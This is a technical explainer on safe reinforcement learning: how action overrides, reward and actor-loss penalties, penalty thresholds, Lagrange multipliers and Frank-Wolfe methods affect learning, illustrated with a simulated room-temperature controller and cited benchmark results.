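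TD3's critic does take an action as input, and here the versions differ in where aliasing appears. In the environment version, an accurate critic assigns the same value to all aliases. It is flat beyond the bound, so its slope gives the actor no direction back. In the policy version, the critic avoids this region, but the projection's Jacobian is rank-deficient. (The Jacobian is the table of derivatives da/dπ for all combinations of actions, and rank-deficient means that some change in the proposal has no effect on the executed action.)

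The flat critic is the milder problem in practice, because a neural network rarely learns a perfectly flat region and the remaining slope can guide the actor back toward the bound. The zero in the Jacobian, by contrast, is exact regardless of how well the critic has learned.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a quadrotor in a single fixed state, where they updated the proposed action 50 times. Without an override, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With the override in the environment, the proposal stayed outside the safe set, and its projection also missed the best action. With the override in the policy, the proposal made no progress perpendicular to the safe set's boundary.

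Overrides that switch to a fixed fallback controller have similar problems. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes how the switch blocks the actor's gradient and replaces different unsafe proposals with the same executed action. The sudden changes of controller also make gradient estimates noisier and bias the critic.

#### Three remedies

When the override is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract w times the squared gap between the proposed and executed actions from the reward. The critic's value estimate is then no longer flat outside the bounds, because proposals farther outside receive a larger penalty.

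In the policy version, changing the reward cannot fix the Jacobian, so researchers add the squared gap between the proposed and executed actions to the actor's loss. Markgraf and colleagues call this a per-sample loss, and Di Natale and colleagues use the same term with w = λ/2. Outside the bounds of a single action, this term supplies the actor's only gradient, so it pulls the proposal to the bound and no further. In the room study, the critic's extrapolated slope also acts there, and it may move the proposal into the allowed range if it is right or hold it outside if it is wrong.

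The per-sample loss also depends only on the current step. Suppose an agent heats at full power at 23.9 °C, where the rule allows any action. Two hours later the room is at 24.375 °C, the actor still proposes 1, and the program reduces this to 0.5. The first decision contributed to this override, but its per-sample loss is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a **penalty critic**, a second network that estimates the discounted sum of all penalties after a proposal. In this example, with w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the later gap of 0.5 would add about 0.23 to the estimate for the first decision. The actor then learns to propose actions with a high value from the ordinary critic and a low penalty estimate. This can move proposals into the interior of the allowed set, but it also discourages any action that leads to overrides later, even a worthwhile one.

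#### The four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs per method and ten test episodes per run.

- On the pendulum and the 2D quadrotor, the agent has to hold the system near a balance point. The safe states surround that point, so safety and performance mostly agree.
- The seeker task resembles the one described earlier, but with three obstacles. The best safe actions pass close to them.
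- In the energy task, the agent controls a battery and a heat pump. It has to keep a building near a target temperature at low electricity cost, without letting the temperature leave the range from 18 to 24 °C.

The experiments used penalty weights w of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows average returns for TD3 with the best weight for each method and task. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

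| | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Seeker | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override in the environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| … with reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Override in the policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| … with per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| … with penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the environment version did clearly better on three tasks, because several runs of the policy version failed to converge. Both remedies for the policy version helped on every task. According to the paper's statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the environment version with a reward penalty. The results vary a lot between episodes, with standard deviations of around 20 on the seeker task. Choosing the best of four weights by test score also favors the methods that use a weight.

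The penalty critic did better on the three tasks where safety and performance mostly agree, while the per-sample loss did better on the seeker task, where the best actions lie on the boundary. A possible explanation is that the per-sample loss moves proposed actions to the boundary but not across it. The override counts on the quadrotor fit this. The plain policy version needed almost 200 overrides per episode. The per-sample loss with w = 2 reduced this only to 193, while raising the return from −66.3 to −49.3. The penalty critic reduced overrides to 135.

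On the pendulum, the per-sample loss was also less sensitive to its weight than the reward penalty was. All four weights gave average returns between −8.1 and −8.8 with the per-sample loss, whereas the reward penalty produced −13.2 at w = 0.1 and −45.5 at w = 2.

With A2C, the two versions without remedies gave identical results, as predicted. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty raised the return from −66.1 to −50.3, and the per-sample loss raised it to −58.6. On the pendulum, the per-sample loss reached a return of about −7, compared with −24.6 for the best reward penalty and −177.1 without any remedy. On the seeker task, every remedy made A2C worse.

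The energy results need some caution because the paper's appendix lists identical per-sample figures, including standard deviations, for TD3 and A2C at all four weights. At least one set is probably a copying error, so the −13.6 in the table may be wrong.

The room study's λ of 100 corresponds to w = 50, which is 25 times the highest weight that Markgraf and colleagues tried. The two weights are not directly comparable, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the actions and the critic's slopes. Still, their experiments don't show how the per-sample loss behaves when it dominates training as strongly as it does in the room study.

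Overriding in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as overriding in the environment. The factor was about 3.6 for the seeker, where the program only has to find the nearest point in a known safe set, and about 12 for the energy task. Most of the computing time for policy overriding goes into differentiating the solution of an optimization problem, which clipping a single action doesn't require. Adding a reward penalty or a per-sample loss added almost no computing time.

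### Earlier evidence from 13 algorithms

The benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues tests the arrangement that the room study uses. One of its 13 algorithms is a version of TD3 that trains the critic on executed actions and updates the actor using the critic's gradient at the proposed action. Another trains the critic on proposed actions, which treats the override as part of the environment. The benchmark includes both algorithms with and without a penalty for violating the limits.

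The table shows average scores over ten runs. The arm has two joints, the hopper three, and the runner and walker six.

| Robot and limit | Executed actions | … with penalty | Proposals | … with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, tight torque limit | −4.7 | 9.9 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| Arm, loose power limit | 17.6 | 17.1 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Runner, power limit | 6,062 | 6,759 | 8,255 | 8,475 |
| Hopper, two limits | 987 | 2,245 | 3,179 | 3,261 |
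| Walker, power limit | 1,479 | 4,694 | 4,460 | 4,898 |
| Walker, two limits | 856 | 931 | 3,959 | 4,102 |

Whether the critic is trained on executed or proposed actions matters only when the limit is tight. In that case, training it on executed actions and then evaluating it at other actions works badly. Adding the penalty often helps a great deal, but it rarely makes this method as good as training the critic on proposed actions, which works much better even without a penalty. On the walker with two limits, the penalty has almost no effect.

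This is a reason for caution about using the room study's formula for robots with several coupled actions, but it is weaker evidence against using the formula in the room. The benchmark's penalty grows linearly with the violation rather than with its square, so its gradient doesn't increase as a proposed action moves further outside the bounds. The benchmark's description also doesn't specify whether the penalty is added to the reward or to the actor's loss, though Markgraf and colleagues count it among the studies that penalize the reward. Finally, the room has only one action, and its bounds have no effect most of the time.

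Kasaura and colleagues also tested differentiable projection layers, which took much longer to run and did not clearly outperform the version that trains the critic on proposals and adds a penalty. On the runner, with small training batches to save time, the projection layer with a penalty scored 7,306, compared with 6,787 for the other version. On the walker, it scored 3,292, compared with 3,767.

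### Frank-Wolfe reference actions

Lin and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by never sending a gradient through the projection. They use the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimization technique from 1956 that searches for improvements only within the allowed set. For each state in a training batch, their algorithm takes four steps:

1. It projects the actor's proposal onto the nearest allowed action p.
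2. It reads the critic's slope at p and finds the allowed action c that lies farthest in the direction of improvement.
3. It computes a reference action p + α(c − p), a small step from p toward c.
4. It trains the actor to reduce the squared distance between its proposal and the reference action.

In the room example, suppose the bounds are −1 and 0.5, the actor outputs 0.8 and α is 0.05. The projection gives p = 0.5. If the critic assigns a higher value to less heating at that point, c is −1 and the reference action is 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.425. The actor's output then moves from 0.8 toward 0.425, which is inside the allowed range. If the critic assigns a higher value to more heating, c is 0.5 and the output moves toward the bound.

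The method addresses both weaknesses of the room study's loss. It evaluates the critic only at allowed actions, and it recomputes the target from the current proposal. However, the step length depends on α and the width of the allowed range. For a single action, only the sign of the critic's slope matters, so a slope of 0.01 moves the actor as far as a slope of 5.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, the method beat every alternative. On the simulated runner with a power limit, it scored 6,513, compared with 2,747 for plain projection, 3,065 for projection with a reward penalty and 1,399 for a differentiable projection layer. Only 3% of its proposed actions broke the limit.

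Kasaura and colleagues repeated the runner test with the same limit. The Frank-Wolfe method scored 6,213, close to the original result, while TD3 with a critic trained on proposed actions scored 8,255 and SAC with the same kind of critic scored 9,448. Lin and colleagues had compared their Frank-Wolfe method with projection baselines whose critics learned only from valid actions, so much of its advantage may be due to weak baselines. It was still among the best methods on the arm. The method also becomes slow with large batches when the allowed set is complicated, although a single clipped action would avoid this slowdown.

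### Learning only from executed actions

A badly trained actor may go unnoticed as long as the override stays in place. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained SAC agents to steer teams of simulated robots while a safety filter corrected every dangerous action. When the researchers switched the filter off, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The researchers attribute this partly to aliasing, which lets the critic overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter has always prevented their consequences.

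Their alternative evaluates the critic only on actions that a robot executed. It builds on implicit Q-learning, an offline method that replaces Q(s′, π(s′)) in the critic's target with a separately learned value of the next state. The actor learns to imitate the executed actions in the buffer, giving more weight to those that turned out better than usual.

That alone is not enough, because the filter also keeps near-collisions out of the data. The program therefore generates states in which robots are about to hit an obstacle or each other, uses the filter to compute a safe action for each state, and trains the actor to reproduce that action. As in the room study, the loss is a squared distance to a corrected action, but here the filter corrects the output of a simple goal-seeking controller instead of the actor's own proposal.

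Agents that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter, while those that observed the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

A room controller can keep its bounds permanently, so it matters less whether the actor is safe without them. But made-up states would be even easier to produce there, because the bounds follow from a formula. A program could generate rooms at 25 or 26 °C and teach the actor the rule before the real room gets that warm.

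## Penalties in the reward and how large they must be

How well a penalty in the reward works depends on what it measures and how large it is.

### Penalties on the state and penalties on the action

A state penalty depends on the condition of the system. The room's reward already includes one, which equals the number of degrees outside the comfort band. An action penalty depends on how far the agent's proposal is from what the rule allows. In a room at 24.375 °C with the narrow margins, the state penalty is 0.375 whatever the agent does in that step. A linear action penalty with a weight of 1 is zero for allowed proposals and 0.5 for full power, because full power is 1 and the highest allowed action is 0.5.

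Some industrial problems include both kinds. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine simulated planning and control tasks for safe RL. In its two production scheduling tasks, the agent incurs a cost when stocks leave their permitted range, and another when it proposes batch sizes that the plant cannot carry out.

An action penalty affects the actor quickly because it is part of the reward for the same step as the proposed action. The critic can learn the penalty from that step alone, as long as the replay buffer stores the proposed action. The critic's gradient with respect to the action then points toward less heating.

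A state penalty takes longer. Suppose that heating at full power at 23.9 °C leaves the room 0.1 °C too warm from the fourth to the eighth step afterwards. The reward for the heating step itself shows only the energy cost. The critic first learns that a room at 24.1 °C has a lower value. Through its target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), it then lowers the value of the step before, and so on back to the decision to heat. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for full power eventually falls by

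0.1 × (0.99⁴ + 0.99⁵ + 0.99⁶ + 0.99⁷ + 0.99⁸) ≈ 0.47

If half power would have kept the room within the band, the critic's estimate for half power stays the same. Half power is an action of 0 and full power an action of 1, so the critic's average slope between them also falls by 0.47, and the actor learns to heat less at 23.9 °C. No rule forbids heating at that temperature, so the actor-loss penalty would be zero.

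However, the agent has to overheat the room before the critic can learn any of this. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, reduce this problem by training a model of the system and letting the agent incur most of the penalties in simulated sequences of ten steps. On four simulated robots, their agent had far fewer safety violations than several model-free methods, with similar performance. The model still has to learn from real data, which the agent first collects by taking random actions.

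A penalty can also change which policy is best. An action penalty does not do this if the program clips every action, because the agent can propose the clipped action directly and get the same result without the penalty. Without clipping, an action penalty can change the best policy because breaking the rule reduces the agent's reward. A state penalty can change the best policy with or without clipping, since avoiding it may take more energy.

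The driving study by Huang and colleagues compares the two ways a penalty can reach the actor. They penalized the difference between the agent's policy and one that imitates a human driver, either through the value estimates or only in the actor's loss. In three test settings, agents with the penalty in the value estimates completed 96%, 96% and 84% of their trips, compared with 92%, 90% and 80% for agents with it only in the actor's loss. Plain SAC completed 78%, 78% and 74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra feedback helped the critic because the ordinary reward arrived only at the end of a trip. However, each percentage comes from 50 trips, so the two methods differ by only two or three trips per setting. The difference also can't be attributed to the penalty's placement alone, because its weight was fixed in the value estimates and adjustable in the actor's loss.

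### When breaking the limit pays

Suppose a controller acts once an hour and keeps the room at 20.8 °C, 0.2 °C below the daytime limit, for one hour. The penalty is 0.2. If this also saves half a kilowatt of heating, worth 0.25 under the room study's weights, the agent gains 0.05 overall. The best policy therefore breaks the limit, and more training will only make the agent break it more consistently. If the engineer doubles the penalty to 0.4, the agent would lose 0.15 by breaking the limit, so it keeps the room at 21 °C.

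The agent is indifferent at a weight of 1.25. If every further tenth of a degree saves the same amount of energy, the agent lets the room get as cold as it can at any weight below 1.25 and keeps exactly to the limit at any weight above it, so no weight makes it settle at 20.9 °C. The savings are close to constant in a real room, because heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. This switch between extremes may be why the agent in the room study stopped using energy altogether when the researchers multiplied the energy weight by eight.

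A squared penalty, by contrast, shrinks the violation as its weight k grows but never quite eliminates it, because the penalty rises very slowly near the limit. At d degrees below the limit the penalty is kd², so a further small drop in temperature increases it by 2kd per degree and improves the rest of the reward by 1.25 per degree. The agent therefore settles where the two rates are equal, at d = 0.625/k, which is 0.625 °C too cold with k = 1 and about 0.06 °C too cold with k = 10.

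### A penalty that outweighs any gain

If a limit really matters, the engineer can make the penalty so large that no gain could be worth it. Suppose the rewards without the penalty always lie within a range of width R. Two policies can then differ by at most R in each step, and their discounted returns by at most

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

A one-off penalty larger than R/(1 − γ) outweighs anything the agent could gain by breaking the limit. With R = 1, the penalty has to exceed 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

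This assumes that the agent can still avoid the violation at the last moment. A cart that is moving too fast may be certain to hit the wall several steps before it does. If the violation follows H steps after the decision that made it unavoidable, the agent discounts the penalty by γ^H, so the penalty has to exceed

R/(γ^H(1 − γ))

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 111 for a delay of 10 steps and 262 for a delay of 96 steps, which is a day in the room. When the delay is long, an agent with a lower γ needs a much larger penalty. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, the threshold is about 1,940.

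Thomas and colleagues charge the penalty in every step instead. Once the system enters an unsafe state, it stays there forever and the agent loses C per step. They prove that an optimal agent always chooses safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a charge of 0.11 per step is enough. It can be so small because the agent also forgoes rewards of up to 1 per step. Together, the two losses add up to 111 over time, the same as the one-off penalty.

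What happens after a violation therefore matters a great deal. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, derive a threshold for tasks that end when the system fails. With γ = 0.99 and failure at most 10 steps after it becomes unavoidable, their formula gives about 13 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but about 112 if they lie between −1 and 0. In the first case, failing already costs the agent its future rewards. In the second, failing spares it future losses, so the penalty has to outweigh that relief. (The room's rewards are negative too, but a violation there does not end the task.)

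They also prove that, in theory, any penalty above the threshold makes the best policy overall the best of all safe policies, so an engineer who doesn't know the exact threshold can err on the high side.

Chance raises the threshold further. If the careful policy lowers the probability of a violation by only 10 percentage points, the agent counts only a tenth of the penalty when it compares the two policies, so the penalty must be ten times as large. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build this into a formula for tasks without discounting:

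penalty = (r_max − r_min) · D/C

D is the longest expected time until the task ends, and C is the smallest difference that the choice of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. For a reward range of 1, D = 100 and C = 0.1, the penalty is 1,000. They also state that every smaller penalty produces unsafe policies. This is not true in general, because some tasks already reward the safe outcome more and need no penalty.

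Since D and C are hard to measure, their algorithm uses the range of the agent's value estimates instead. If these have ranged from −20 to 30, the penalty for a violation is 50. They report that simulated robots trained with this penalty learned to avoid hazards, while those trained with earlier methods often kept hitting them. They had changed one of the standard tasks so that any collision ended it, which suits a one-off penalty. One penalty can also make later ones larger, because a penalty of 50 may push the lowest value estimate below −20 and so widen the range. They consider this useful in random environments, where the penalty needs to grow.

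All these thresholds depend on the range of the ordinary rewards. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, asks whether a program trained to help people continues to do so when its own task becomes more rewarding. In one example, helping is worth 3. With a penalty of 10 for causing harm, the program prefers harm once its own task is worth more than 13. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,003. If the value of every action lies between −M and M, the penalty has to exceed 2M, and if the values have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is enough. An engineer who raises the energy weight in the room's reward therefore has to recheck the penalty, but would not have to recheck a hard bound.

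### How a very large penalty can disrupt learning

In the example above, a weight of only 1.25 was enough for the room, while the worst-case formula gives 100. The larger weight is harmless in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

Part of the problem is that the critic minimizes squared error, so rare large errors dominate. Suppose a batch of 256 steps contains one unexpected penalty of 100, and the critic's other errors are around 1. That single step contributes about 10,000 to the total squared error, and the other 255 steps together contribute about 255. The update mostly corrects the estimate for the one violation, but because the critic is a single network, it also changes the estimates for many harmless states. Those estimates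 are then used to compute the targets for other states.

With a large penalty, value estimates must also be more precise. In the example of the cold hour, the two options differed by 0.05. If values reach −100, an error of 0.1% is 0.1, which is enough to reverse the choice.

The third difficulty arises near the limit, where the true value may drop by 100 within a fraction of a degree. A neural network tends to smooth this change, so part of the drop can extend into the comfort band. The actor then follows a steep slope away from acceptable temperatures.

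Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the trade-off in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random action replaces the agent's chosen one in a quarter of its moves. The agent loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 at the goal. They tried lava penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones lengthened training. This agent kept its values in a table, so the slowdown does not depend on a neural network. A run with a penalty in the reward also failed in the room study, as the next section describes.

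### Graded penalties and potential-based shaping

A designer can start the penalty before the limit instead of raising it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) trains an agent to turn a spacecraft without pointing its telescope at a bright object such as the sun. The agent loses 10 points per step inside the forbidden zone. Outside it, the penalty falls exponentially with distance from the edge, to about 3.2 at one degree, 1 at two degrees and 0.3 at three.

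In 10,000 simulated maneuvers, the trained agent still entered the zone in 2.66% of cases. With a safety filter added, there were no violations, and performance dropped only slightly: the average reward fell from 7,282 to 7,233, and the average maneuver time rose from 27.8 to 28.5 seconds. An overly cautious filter setting also prevented every violation, but maneuvers took 37.2 seconds.

The paper's conclusion that a penalty alone can't guarantee safety is less general than it sounds, because the penalty tested was small compared with the other rewards. The agent earns up to 10 points per step once it points at the target, so a shortcut through the zone may yield a higher return if the detour is long. With ordinary rewards from about −1 to 10 and γ = 0.99, the worst-case formula would require a one-off penalty of about 1,100. Some of the violations may therefore have increased the agent's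 expected return. However, even a large enough penalty makes only the optimal policy safe, and training rarely finds that policy exactly.

Yang and Ben-Larbi describe their penalty as reward shaping, a broad term for changing the reward to guide learning. Potential-based shaping is a special kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

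F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the system moves from s to s′. Over a whole run, the potentials in the middle cancel:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and, in tasks that end, the final potential is zero, the discounted shaping rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

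For the room, Φ could be minus the number of degrees outside the band. When the temperature rises from 24 to 24.4 °C, the agent loses 0.396. If the temperature stays there for a step, the agent gains 0.004, and when it returns to 24 °C, the agent gains 0.4. The agent gets an early sign that overheating is bad, but after discounting, the loss and the two gains add up to exactly zero.

Shaping of this kind therefore can't enforce a limit. If the agent gains from a cold hour under the original reward, it still gains after shaping. Shaping is useful when an engineer already has the right objective and wants the agent to learn it faster. To change the objective, the engineer can use an ordinary penalty, which works because the agent never gets the deducted reward back.

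### Adjusting the weight during training

A fixed weight sets a price for violations, but engineers often have a level in mind, such as an average of at most 0.1 °C outside the band. A Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the program adjusts until the agent reaches that level. After each round of training, the program computes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(violation − permitted level))

where η is a step size. If the average violation is 0.3 °C and η is 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. Once the violation drops below 0.1 °C, λ starts to fall and the agent can pay more attention to energy. With η = 0, λ never moves and is an ordinary fixed weight.

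The method tends to oscillate because λ lags behind the agent's behavior. λ rises as long as the agent violates the limit, so the penalty may already be too high by the time the agent complies. The agent then becomes overcautious, λ falls too far, and the violations return.

Massiani and colleagues show that even a well-chosen penalty may not produce the behavior the designer wants. In their example, the agent can take a risky action that earns a reward but leads to failure, and the designer wants it to take that action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, any frequency from 0 to 100% is equally good. The paper concludes that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that permit some risk.

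A single multiplier also gives the penalty the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this can make an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Earlier work trained a network to output a separate λ for each state, but training oscillated even more because correcting λ in one state also changed it in similar states.

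Their method makes two changes. The first is an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation. If F(s) is the expected violation after state s and the limit is active there, the actor's loss includes

λ(s)F(s) + (ρ/2)F(s)²

The actor's update uses the slope of this expression, which weights changes in F by λ + ρF. With λ = 2, ρ = 1.5 and F = 0.4, the weight is 2.6. The weight rises as soon as a new violation increases F, before the program has updated λ.

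The second change concerns how the multiplier network learns. Earlier methods nudged its weights in the direction that raised λ where violations occurred. Zhang and colleagues compute a target for each state,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

and train the network to reproduce it, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the example, the target is also 2.6. The program updates the multiplier network only once every 200 policy updates, so that the policy has time to adapt. It raises ρ by 1% at a time while violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5.

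They combined the method with SAC and tested it on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. The agents ranged from a simple point to a four-legged robot, and had to avoid obstacles, respect speed limits or stay within boundaries. F, the discounted number of future violations, was allowed to reach 0.1. With γ = 0.99, this limit permits a 10% chance of a violation now, or a violation that is certain to happen about 230 steps later, so the agents did not have to be perfectly safe.

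Across the eight tasks, the method balanced reward and safety better overall than the seven other methods. SAC with a single multiplier and SAC with the earlier kind of multiplier network both oscillated strongly. Keeping the squared penalty but training the network the old way increased the oscillations, so the supervised targets do help reduce them. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, since λ rose around obstacles when an agent moved faster and needed more room to brake.

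The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the resulting policy is optimal, but only if the return is concave and the violations are convex in the policy, meaning that mixing two policies never does worse than the average of the two. Control problems with neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. However, the experiments were run in simulation, where violations during training do no harm. In a real room, training would involve real violations, because the multipliers can rise only after the agent has broken the limits.

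### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that a fixed penalty can miss the best permitted solution whatever its weight. Suppose the task is to minimize cos x for angles from 0 to 90°, and sin x must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted angle is 30°. With a fixed penalty of weight c, the designer minimizes cos x + c · sin x. This gives 90° for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0° for any c above 1, which is needlessly strict. No value of c gives 30°. A multiplier finds the right angle if the program damps its updates.

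However, this example penalizes all of sin x, including the permitted part. If the penalty applies only to the excess, c · max(sin x − 0.5, 0), every c above about 1.73 gives exactly 30°. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism. The room's temperature term is such a penalty, since it is zero inside the band, and so is the failure penalty of Massiani and colleagues. For such penalties, the designer only needs a large enough weight, which is much easier to find than one exact value.

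Their second argument is that fixed penalties take a lot of work to tune. They had to train a network seven times with different penalties before close enough to half of its weights were zero. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of 70%, while 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. The multiplier version reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the closest fixed penalty, and took about 5% longer per run. Both tests are supervised learning, where the data stay the same during training. In RL the data change with the policy, and the oscillations that Zhang and colleagues describe suggest that multipliers need more care there.

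The third argument is about accountability. A limit such as "at most 24 °C" is either met or not, and anyone who relaxes it has to say so. Lowering a penalty weight during ordinary tuning also weakens the requirement, but people may not notice. For the room, raising the energy weight has the same effect as lowering the discomfort weight, although the written comfort band stays the same.

Penalties are the better choice where briefly exceeding a limit is undesirable but acceptable. Ramirez and colleagues accept them for preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, where a constraint would set a sharper limit than the problem justifies. A bedroom at 20.8 °C for an hour is a small nuisance. If the occupants would accept it to save a certain amount of energy, a penalty represents their preference exactly, and an agent that sometimes lets the room cool down is doing what they want.

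A penalty also works when the controller can't always meet a limit. In a room with only a radiator, the sun can push the temperature above 24 °C whatever the agent does. A fixed penalty still gives the agent a reason to prefer 24.2 °C to 25 °C. A multiplier tuned for zero violations would keep growing, which at least shows the engineer that the requirement is impossible. The weight of a fixed penalty has to reflect how much the discomfort matters, and the engineer should check the resulting temperatures as well as the reward.

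## The two methods tested on room temperature control

Di Natale and colleagues trained 14 agents to control the simulated bedroom in the NEST building. Two had no expert rule. Eight combined clipping with the actor-loss penalty, each with a different pair of margins. The other four had the penalty in the reward instead, with m = 0 and n set to 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1 °C. In both places, the penalty was λ/2 times the squared difference between the proposed and the executed action, but λ was 100 in the actor's loss and 10 in the reward.

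Training episodes lasted up to three days and came from random points in three years of data. After every simulated day of training (96 steps of 15 minutes), the researchers tested the agent on 50 three-day sequences it had not trained on. They tracked each agent for 500 simulated days.

### Days of data needed to match an on-off controller

The researchers measured learning speed by counting the days until an agent's test reward reached −2.95, the reward achieved by two industrial on-off controllers. In winter, one controller switches the heating on and off around a target half a degree above the lower comfort limit. The other starts heating at full power when the room reaches the lower limit and stops once the room has warmed by one degree.

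The plain agents needed roughly 200 days to reach −2.95. All eight agents with the actor-loss penalty reached it much sooner, the fastest in 29 days. The first version of the paper described the speedup as almost an order of magnitude, while the version Di Natale and colleagues presented at a conference in Singapore in December 2023 gives a factor of six to seven, which fits the numbers better. The reward penalty helped less, though with n = 0.25 it halved the time a plain agent needed. Agents with the actor-loss penalty learned two to three times faster than those with the reward penalty. The reward-penalty agent with n = 0.1 never reached −2.95.

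Most settings appear to have been run only once, but testing eight pairs of margins partly makes up for this. If the rule had no effect on speed, there would be only a 1 in 45 chance that the two plain agents would be the slowest of these ten.

It is less clear how much of the speed-up comes from learning. The program also clips actions during tests, so an agent with bounds scores better than a plain one before it has learned anything. On the three March days the researchers plotted, the untrained agents with bounds kept the room at acceptable temperatures because they had to stop heating at n degrees above the limit. The occupants benefit either way, but an actor with bounds that reaches −2.95 after 29 days may not have learned what a plain actor learns in 200.

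The 29 days are also more varied than a month in a real building. They consist of about ten or more short episodes from different seasons and years, whereas an agent that starts in a real bedroom in January gets only winter data in its first month.

### Best rewards within 500 days

The ranking changes when agents are compared by their best test reward in the first 500 days. The two plain agents reached −2.64 and −2.75, where higher is better.

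| n | Actor-loss penalty, m = 0 | Actor-loss penalty, m above 0 | Reward penalty, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | −2.85 | −2.83 (m = 0.5) | −2.58 |
| 0.5 °C | −2.58 | −2.74 (m = 0.25) | −2.44 |
| 0.25 °C | −2.51 | −2.62 (m = 0.2) | −2.37 |
| 0.1 °C | −2.46 | −2.46 (m = 0.075) | −3.69 |

The best agent used the reward penalty. When both penalties used the same margins, the reward penalty beat the actor-loss penalty by 0.14 to 0.27 points at each of the three wider settings of n. At the tightest setting, the reward-penalty agent did worse than the on-off controllers. The reward-penalty agents also performed more consistently than the others after a few hundred days.

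These points are on a smaller scale than the reward formula would give, probably because the program normalizes temperatures. Di Natale and colleagues report energy and discomfort separately, and their figures fit a deduction of about 0.18 points per degree-hour outside the comfort band and 0.09 per kWh. The 0.09-point gap between the best reward-penalty agent (−2.37) and the best actor-loss agents (−2.46) therefore equals half a degree-hour of discomfort, or 1 kWh, over three days.

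Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The two plain agents had identical settings and still differed by 0.11. In the companion paper, Di Natale and colleagues trained ten plain agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the noise. Most reached a best reward between −2.25 and −2.3, but one reached only −2.51. The team concluded that researchers should always do several runs, but the study of expert rules mostly did not include repeat runs.

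Taking the best of 500 test results also distorts the comparison, because it favors an agent whose performance fluctuates. Such an agent is more likely to get an unusually good result than a steady one with the same average. The reward-penalty agents were steadier late in training, so their typical lead may be larger than the table shows.

The two actor-loss agents with n = 1 ended below both plain agents, so a loose rule gave them a faster start but not a better result at 500 days. The results also do not establish how good any of these agents would become with more training. The plain agents in the companion paper trained for much longer and mostly surpassed every agent in the table, although the test sequences may not have been the same. Di Natale and colleagues conclude that their method retains good final performance, but 500 days is too early to tell whether the bounds or the penalty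 would limit it.

### Why n had more effect than m

In both actor-loss columns, the best reward rises each time n gets smaller. If n had no effect, four independent runs would fall in that order 1 time in 24, and two sets of four would both do so 1 time in 576. Learning also became faster as n shrank. The effect of n is the best-supported result about the margins, even though each setting was run only once.

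Raising m from zero had no consistent effect. The best reward improved by 0.02 at n = 1, got worse by 0.16 and 0.11 at the next two settings, and did not change at n = 0.1. The learning curves with and without m were very similar.

Di Natale and colleagues attribute the effect of n to the amount of knowledge in the rule, because a tighter bound excludes more bad actions and the agent wastes less time on them. But they also varied n over a much wider range than m. Lowering n from 1 to 0.1 reduces the temperature at which the upper bound first limits an untrained agent by 0.64 °C, while the largest change in m, from 0 to 0.5, raises it by only 0.15 °C. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a large m, and m can never exceed n.

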